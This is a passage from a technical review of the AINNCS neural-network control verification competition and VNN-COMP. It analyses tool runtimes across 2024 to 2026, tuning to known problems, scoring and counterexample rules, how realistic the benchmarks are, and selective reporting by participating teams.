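Sasaki and colleagues warn that readers should also allow for the efficiency of the programming languages. CORA and NNV use MATLAB, JuliaReach uses Julia, and immrax uses JAX, a Python library that compiles code as it runs. But tools written in the same language can still differ widely in speed. In 2025, NNV took between 3.4 and 5.4 seconds on each VerticalCAS instance, whatever the verdict, while CORA, also in MATLAB, needed at most 0.2 seconds. NNV's nearly constant time suggests a fixed startup time, which would make up most of the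 total on tiny problems and hardly matter on long ones.

CROWN-Reach and immrax can use graphics processors to analyse many boxes at once, but the published description of the server lists none. It is unclear how much this slows the two tools. The effect may be limited because the competition's networks are small and CROWN-Reach analyses the plant on the CPU anyway. The missing hardware would matter more for larger networks.

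### Gains that recover earlier losses

The problems have not changed since 2024, so the times from the last three editions should be easy to compare. The table lists some of these times, in seconds.

| Tool and instance | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach, TORA with the ReLU controller | 184 | 232 | 66 |
| JuliaReach, double pendulum, "less robust" | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 |
| JuliaReach, attitude control | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
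| CORA, quadrotor | 215 | 30 | 33 |
| CORA, TORA with the ReLU/tanh controller | 12.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| NNV, navigation, robust controller | 1,903 | 405 | Not entered |
| NNV, single pendulum | 471 | 99 | Not entered |
| NNV, airplane | 8 | 36 | Not entered |

Sasaki and colleagues compare JuliaReach's times in 2026 with those of 2025. The double pendulum took 14 minutes in 2026, down from 40 in 2025, but it had taken 25 in 2024. JuliaReach was therefore 2.9 times as fast on this problem as in 2025, and 1.8 times as fast as in 2024. More than half of the 26 minutes saved in 2026 made up for the slowdown in 2025. On TORA, that share was 29 percent.

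JuliaReach's developers used the same number of boxes and the same settings in all three years, so its method did not cause these swings. They rewrote their libraries for Taylor models in 2026, partly because updates to the Julia compiler had made the old code much slower. Those updates probably caused the slowdown in 2025.

The organisers did not mention that slowdown at the time. In the 2025 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note faster times for CORA and NNV and otherwise very similar results, but JuliaReach was slower than in 2024 on eight of its 13 instances outside VerticalCAS. In 2026, it was slower than in 2025 on three, including attitude control, and Sasaki and colleagues do not mention these slowdowns either. Comparing each new time with the tool's best earlier time would avoid counting a recovery from a slowdown as progress.

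The gain also depends on the starting year, and would look much larger than in the table if measured from 2023. In the 2024 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list JuliaReach's proof for TORA's ReLU controller among results that were up to ten times faster than in 2023.

CORA's gain on the quadrotor came entirely in 2025, and the small rise since then is close to the noise.

A longer time can also be a sign of progress. In 2025, CORA's times rose steeply on the standard navigation controller because it found a proof, and on the cart-pole because it covered more starting states. The average time per instance alone would suggest that the tool had become worse.

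In 2025, NNV became 3.5 to 4.7 times as fast on the four instances where its developers split the initial set. The number of boxes did not change on the three of these with published counts. On the cruise control problem and TORA's ReLU controller, where the developers report no split, NNV was slightly slower than before. These results would fit a change in how NNV distributes boxes over the processor's cores, although its developers give no reason. The airplane problem took four times as long as in 2024, which the report does not discuss.

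### Tuning to known problems

Because the developers know the problems in advance, their settings vary widely from problem to problem. JuliaReach's error tolerance, for example, ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for spacecraft docking.

As Holzinger and Ladner point out, someone outside the team usually lacks this knowledge and runs the tool with its default settings. The competition therefore measures what a tool can do when its own developers run it. In 2024, CORA returned "unknown" on the standard navigation controller before its developers used recursive splitting, and that first result is probably closer to what a newcomer would get.

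In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed an additional "out of the box" comparison, in which developers would face problems they had not seen and could not adjust their tools' settings. The aim was to learn how easy the tools are to use and how much they can do automatically. The idea does not appear in the category reports of 2025 and 2026.

The organisers of the category for linear dynamics similarly add secret problems in a standard format shortly before the evaluation, so that participants cannot tune their tools to them. Ladner describes this as an experiment in 2025 and writes that the previous edition had done the same. Holzinger and Ladner report that it continued in 2026. Neither repeatability report gives the tools' results on the secret problems, so the reports do not show how much performance depends on tuning. The trial was also small, since only CORA and JuliaReach took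 part in the category, according to the 2026 report on linear systems.

Secret problems would be harder to introduce for neural network controllers. A tool can only solve an unfamiliar problem if it can read the problem from a file, and the AINNCS requirements are still in plain text. The special code that CORA and JuliaReach need for VerticalCAS would not work on an unfamiliar system of the same type. A simpler first step would be to keep the known plants and networks and change only the initial sets. The tools would need no new code, and the developers could not choose the boxes in advance.

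### Who proposes the problems

Participants choose the problems in a forum on the ARCH website, where anyone can register. At least eight of the 12 problems come from people who build the tools. TORA and the unicycle come from Sherlock's developers, the two pendulums and the airplane from a co-developer of OVERT and a colleague, and the VerticalCAS encounter from the group behind VenMAS. The equations for cruise control appear in a paper by NNV's developers, and the navigation networks come from the CORA group.

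Developers propose systems that their own method can express, which gives them an advantage at first. The advantage often ends when a tool leaves the competition and its problem stays, as happened with Sherlock, OVERT and VenMAS. Of the teams behind the eight problems, only CORA's took part in 2026. On its own navigation task, CORA was ten times as fast as CROWN-Reach with the robust controller but took three times as long with the standard one.

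The narrow group of proposers may matter more for which problems are left out. Nobody has much reason to propose a system that no existing tool can handle, and all the participants should approve each addition. The docking and cart-pole problems, both still open, are exceptions.

### The rules of VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP, the competition for neural networks in isolation, compares tools by ranking them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that thirteen tools took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN, the verifier on which CROWN-Reach is built, came first, NNV fifth and CORA sixth.

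Every network and property comes in a standard file format. The first version of VNN-LIB, the property language, had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. A new version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and parsers for several programming languages. An AINNCS format would need the same care so that tools don't read the same file differently.

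The organisers run the tools on rented computers. Each team chooses between machines of equal cost, some with a graphics processor and others with more CPU cores. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor. Every instance has a time limit, and the organisers measure each tool's start-up time and allow for it. A tool earns no extra points for finishing before the limit.

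The points for each instance are as follows:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct proof or correct counterexample | 10 |
| Unknown, timeout or crash | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −150 |

With this penalty, a tool that is right with probability p scores 10p − 150(1 − p) points per answer on average, so answering raises its expected score only if p is above 93.75 percent. If GoTube's error rate in 2024 had been 10 percent, the highest its 90 percent confidence level permits, it would have lost an average of 6 points per "verified" verdict under these rules.

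The organisers usually do not know the right answer beforehand. When two tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that produces it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the violation appears, the other tool's proof was wrong.

Under this rule, a false proof goes unpunished if no competitor finds a counterexample. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe an error of this kind in Marabou, which came third that year. On one group of networks, an optimisation program that Marabou relied on could report that no counterexample existed when there should have been one. The rival α,β-CROWN team discovered the problem.

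### Disputes over counterexamples

Checking counterexamples has also caused disagreements. In 2024, teams were supposed to submit each counterexample's input and the network's output for it, but some outputs were missing or differed from what the organisers' software computed. The rules did not cover this case, so the organisers ignored the submitted outputs and used the ones they had computed. They also published a second ranking in an appendix, with penalties for wrong or missing outputs.

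The 2026 edition addressed the problem that two contradictory answers could both count as correct. To allow for rounding errors, earlier editions accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed a violation. For example, if a property requires an output below 0 and the network's highest possible output is −0.00005, the property holds. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input that produces −0.00005 would still pass as a counterexample.

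Under the new rule, a counterexample proves a violation only if it meets the conditions exactly when the organisers run the network. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the organisers cannot use the result to penalise another tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this is a compromise, since the organisers' own computation also rounds.

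In a closed loop, the same check involves solving the plant's equations as well as running the network. The AINNCS organisers could still do it by asking for the starting state of every claimed violation and running a validated simulation from that state in CORA or JuliaReach. This would have exposed both of immrax's disputed verdicts, on the single pendulum and on attitude control.

### The case for an unranked contest

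Applying the VNN-COMP formula to the 2026 results shows how a ranking would affect AINNCS. The formula divides a tool's points on each problem by the best tool's points, multiplies the result by 100, and adds up the 12 scores. The first column of scores counts only proofs for the full initial set, and the second also counts partial proofs.

| Tool | Full proofs only | Partial proofs included |
|---|---|---|
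| CROWN-Reach | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| CORA | 950 | 1,050 |
| JuliaReach | 800 | 1,000 |
| immrax | −2,783 | −2,783 |

The winner depends only on whether CORA's cart-pole proof counts, since it covers just 2.6 percent of the initial set. immrax's score is lower than if it had not taken part. Most AINNCS problems have only one instance, so a tool loses 1,500 points after scaling for one wrong answer. In VNN-COMP, where a problem may have 100 instances, it would lose about 15. immrax's developers could have avoided the penalty by withholding two results, but the reports would then have contained less information about continuous feedback.

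These scores illustrate why the AINNCS organisers prefer to describe the tools without ranking them. With 12 very different problems, a total score depends mostly on which problems are in the set. An unranked contest can also admit tools that solve a slightly different task, such as GoTube, which gives statistical guarantees. Its participants have less to lose by reporting failures and partial results, which show other researchers where the methods fail. Sasaki and colleagues add that journals and conferences usually expect new techniques, so a broad survey of existing tools would be hard to publish there.

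The drawback is that nobody has to resolve a contradiction. A penalty would have given immrax's developers a strong reason to settle their conflicting entries for attitude control. Two of VNN-COMP's practices would help even without a ranking. Its organisers check every counterexample, and in 2024, according to Brix and colleagues, teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test instances.

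## How far the problems are from systems in use

Better rules would make the tools easier to compare, but only on 12 small systems. None of their networks has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, according to Sasaki and colleagues. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) gave the same limits on neurons and layers for the first edition. Only the maximum numbers of inputs and outputs have grown, from five and two in 2019 to 12 and six in the airplane problem.

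### The size of the networks

The docking problem has the largest controller with a published size, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 67,000 weights. The VNN-COMP 2026 problems that Ladner and colleagues describe include one built on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, or 2,000 times as many. The α,β-CROWN tool was entered in every VNN-COMP problem that year, though it may not have fully solved each one.

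The difference in difficulty is smaller than the difference in size, because an AINNCS tool has to analyse the network again at every control period, up to 500 times.

The network also does not always take up most of the computing time. In 2019, Sherlock's developers measured how much of the tool's running time went to the network and how much to the plant. On the unicycle, whose network has 500 neurons, the plant took 97 percent of the time and the network less than 2 percent. On Sherlock-Benchmark-7, the network took 96 percent. Larger networks would therefore make some problems much harder and barely change others, at least for a tool like Sherlock.

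### Exact equations and exact readings

The plants are equations with fixed parameters, and some are physically unrealistic. The two pendulums have no friction, and their gravity is 1, compared with 9.8 m/s² on Earth. The controllers receive the state without measurement error.

Only the unicycle problem includes a disturbance, a small error in the car's acceleration. Over the full 10 seconds, this error could move the car by about 0.005 if the controller did not correct for it. The target area is 1.2 long and 0.4 wide.

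*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that shows what the problems leave out. The vehicle follows a pipe or cable on the seabed and avoids obstacles. It has no GPS, currents push it around, its engineers only partly know its dynamics, and it perceives the pipe through sonar. Farrell and colleagues verified the networks that label the sonar images and some aspects of the closed loop.

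Sonar or camera input is hard to include in a closed-loop proof because the tool needs a formula for what the sensor would record in each state. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a network inside a larger program as the middle of three functions. The first turns things in the world into numbers, the network processes them, and the last turns the result into an answer or an action. In the competition, the first function only passes on the state variables, sometimes rescaled. For a camera, it would have to produce the whole image from the position of every object in view, and a formula for that is rarely available.

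A machine can also differ from the exact equations that model it. Farrell and colleagues describe another case, a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it and tested them in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. A proof about the equations would not have revealed this, because it relies on the model just as a simulation does.

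The verified network is an idealisation too. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include the AINNCS organiser Taylor Johnson, point out that verifiers generally reason about exact real numbers, whereas the program that runs rounds its calculations. They want tools to verify the actual programs. Rounding is unlikely to change the result on a problem with a wide margin, such as cruise control. A wrong scaling formula, like the one printed for a TORA controller, is a more serious mismatch.

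The short time horizons and small initial sets suit a tool that runs during operation, so they are less artificial than they look. The underwater vehicle's engineers use reachability analysis online to account for uncertainty in its surroundings. For this, the initial set only needs to cover the uncertainty about the present state, and a few seconds of prediction may be enough if the tool keeps repeating the analysis.

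Speed is then the main obstacle to online analysis. In 2026 JuliaReach analysed 5 seconds of cruise control in half a second, which would be fast enough. CORA took 33 seconds to analyse 5 seconds of the quadrotor's flight, though it started from a much larger set of initial states than an online analysis would need.

### What the organisers planned to add

The organisers have known about most of these gaps for years. The table lists additions they planned or considered in the reports of 2019, 2021 (Johnson and colleagues), and 2022 and 2024 (both Manzanas Lopez and colleagues).

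| Addition | When they raised it | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid and tanh neurons | 2019 | In the set since 2020 |
| Linear plants | 2021 | Spacecraft docking, since 2022 |
| More complex networks | 2021 | Same limits on neurons and layers as in 2019 |
| Plants that switch between modes | 2021, 2022, 2024 | None |
| Plants that are themselves neural networks | 2024 | None |
| Variants of the ReLU neuron | 2024 | None |

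The competition made only the two easy additions. By 2022 all the tools could handle sigmoid and tanh neurons, and linear equations are simpler to analyse than nonlinear ones. The 2026 report replaces the specific plan for plants that switch between modes with a general call for "richer plant dynamics".

The first edition showed why switching is difficult. The controller for the 2019 cart-pole had two possible pushes. When a computed set contained some states that led to one push and some that led to the other, the tool had to follow two sets, so the number of sets could double at each control step. Verisig's developers split part of the initial set into 100 boxes and proved safety for only the first half second of a four-second run. Each box took 947 seconds on average, for a total of about 26 hours. The organisers concluded that no feasible method existed for systems that combine switching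 with neural network controllers.

VerticalCAS, which is still in the problem set, also switches, but only between networks, and its plant always follows the same equations. Because its initial sets are tiny, the tools also avoid most of the branching.

None of these plans includes camera input or networks with memory. However, NNV's developers say in the 2024 report that the tool can already analyse convolutional networks, which process images, and recurrent networks, which carry information from one reading to the next.

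Errors in the readings would be the easiest gap to close, because CORA already handled them in the tests by Wendl and colleagues. The organisers could add such errors to the existing problems without introducing a new plant or network.

### Larger systems outside the competition

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) collected nine models from seven fields to provide more realistic test systems. The models include a chemical reactor, a wind turbine, a rocket landing and three driving assistants. All are in Simulink, a program in which engineers build a system as a diagram of connected blocks. They have between 56 and 919 blocks.

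Each model came with a traditional controller. The researchers trained networks by reinforcement learning to replace it, tried several learning algorithms and reward functions, and kept the best network for each system. They then compared the two kinds of controller and searched for violations in both.

- The networks did not always outperform the traditional controllers. Some did badly when they had to set several outputs or balance several requirements.
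- Existing search methods, designed for traditional controllers, were not effective enough at finding the networks' failures.
- Combining the two kinds of controller worked better. Of three ways to switch between them, choosing according to the situation was the best in most cases.

These findings reflect the training methods of 2021, and newer ones may produce better controllers. The difference between the study's method and the competition's has lasted longer. Song and colleagues used falsification, which simulates the model with many different inputs, trying to bring each run closer to a violation. It doesn't need the model's equations, so it can handle a model with 900 blocks, but like all simulation it cannot prove safety.

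Both collections include a cruise control problem. In the competition's version, the tools prove safety for every starting state in the set, but only for a lead car that always brakes with the same command. In the version by Song and colleagues, the search can vary the lead car's acceleration, so it can test many kinds of driving, but only one run at a time.

Even the researchers' systems are some way from industrial practice. Companies keep their models secret, so the researchers took theirs from MATLAB toolboxes and published papers. In a 2026 report that grew out of a 2024 workshop, Farrell and colleagues still describe a lack of detailed industry-scale cases in one research community that applies formal methods to autonomous systems.

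Other studies have gone further on the competition's own problems. Examples are Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for their version of VerticalCAS and the tests with faulty readings by Wendl and colleagues. Those tests and the timing comparison by Kochdumper and colleagues broadly agree with the competition's results, but developers of competing tools took part in both, so neither is an independent check.

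### The case for small problems

The open problems are hard for reasons other than size. The two that no sound tool has decided, spacecraft docking and cart-pole, have four state variables each, and the docking plant is linear. Three tools have proved the property for the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables. A benchmark set of large models could leave out difficulties like the thin margin in docking or the 500 control steps of the cart-pole.

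Small problems also make it possible to find the cause of a result. A control period of 0.05 seconds explains the conflicting verdicts on the single pendulum, and anyone can check this with one equation. When a tool fails on a model with 300 blocks, its developers may struggle to tell whether the cause is the network, the plant or the interaction between them.

Keeping the same problems also lets the community follow progress from year to year, as Sasaki and colleagues point out. A new set of problems in 2025 would have hidden JuliaReach's slowdown that year.

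However, success on small systems does not show how well a method works on larger ones. VNN-COMP keeps both small and large problems. Its 2026 set still includes the ACAS Xu networks, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the oldest benchmark in neural network verification. ACAS Xu is another aircraft collision avoidance system.

The first AINNCS report makes a similar suggestion, which is to train several controllers of different sizes for the same plant, so that only the network changes from one test to the next. The competition could start with the cruise control networks with up to ten hidden layers, which it has never used.

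### Who takes part and what they report

Teams decide which problems to enter and do not have to list the others in the reports. The table shows how this affects a tool's apparent success rate in 2026. A problem does not count as decided if the proof covers only a reduced initial set.

| Tool | Instances listed | Decided | Share of those listed | Share of all 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 20 | 87% | 87% |
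| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 21 | 95% | 91% |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 15 | 88% | 65% |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | 6 | 6 | 100% | 26% |

immrax is the most successful tool by the first percentage and the least successful by the second. CORA's developers listed every instance, including the ones it could not solve, and CORA comes last by the first percentage. The missing entries are also hard to interpret. JuliaReach's developers explain that it cannot verify the standard navigation controller, but CROWN-Reach's developers do not mention docking, so readers cannot tell whether they tried it.

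VNN-COMP reduces the same effect with a voting rule for choosing problems. A problem enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it. A single vote puts it into a second track, which the organisers also score. Under such a rule, one interested team could add a switching plant to AINNCS without everyone's approval.

Tools also leave without a stated reason. Sasaki and colleagues do not explain why NNV was absent in 2026. Its developers had not abandoned it, since it came fifth in VNN-COMP that year. A second tool from Vanderbilt University, n2v, came eighth.

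The latest report may understate what existing methods can do, because it omits the results of tools that no longer compete, even results that no other tool has matched. VenMAS proved in 2020 that one VerticalCAS encounter is safe for every permitted choice by the pilot, and POLAR analysed the fast corners of the docking problem in 2022. None of the four tools in 2026 has a result of either kind.

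The tools are also self-selected, since nearly all the published results come from developers who volunteered to run their own tool on problems they knew. A team whose tool failed on most of these problems would have little reason to enter, and its failures would not appear in any report.
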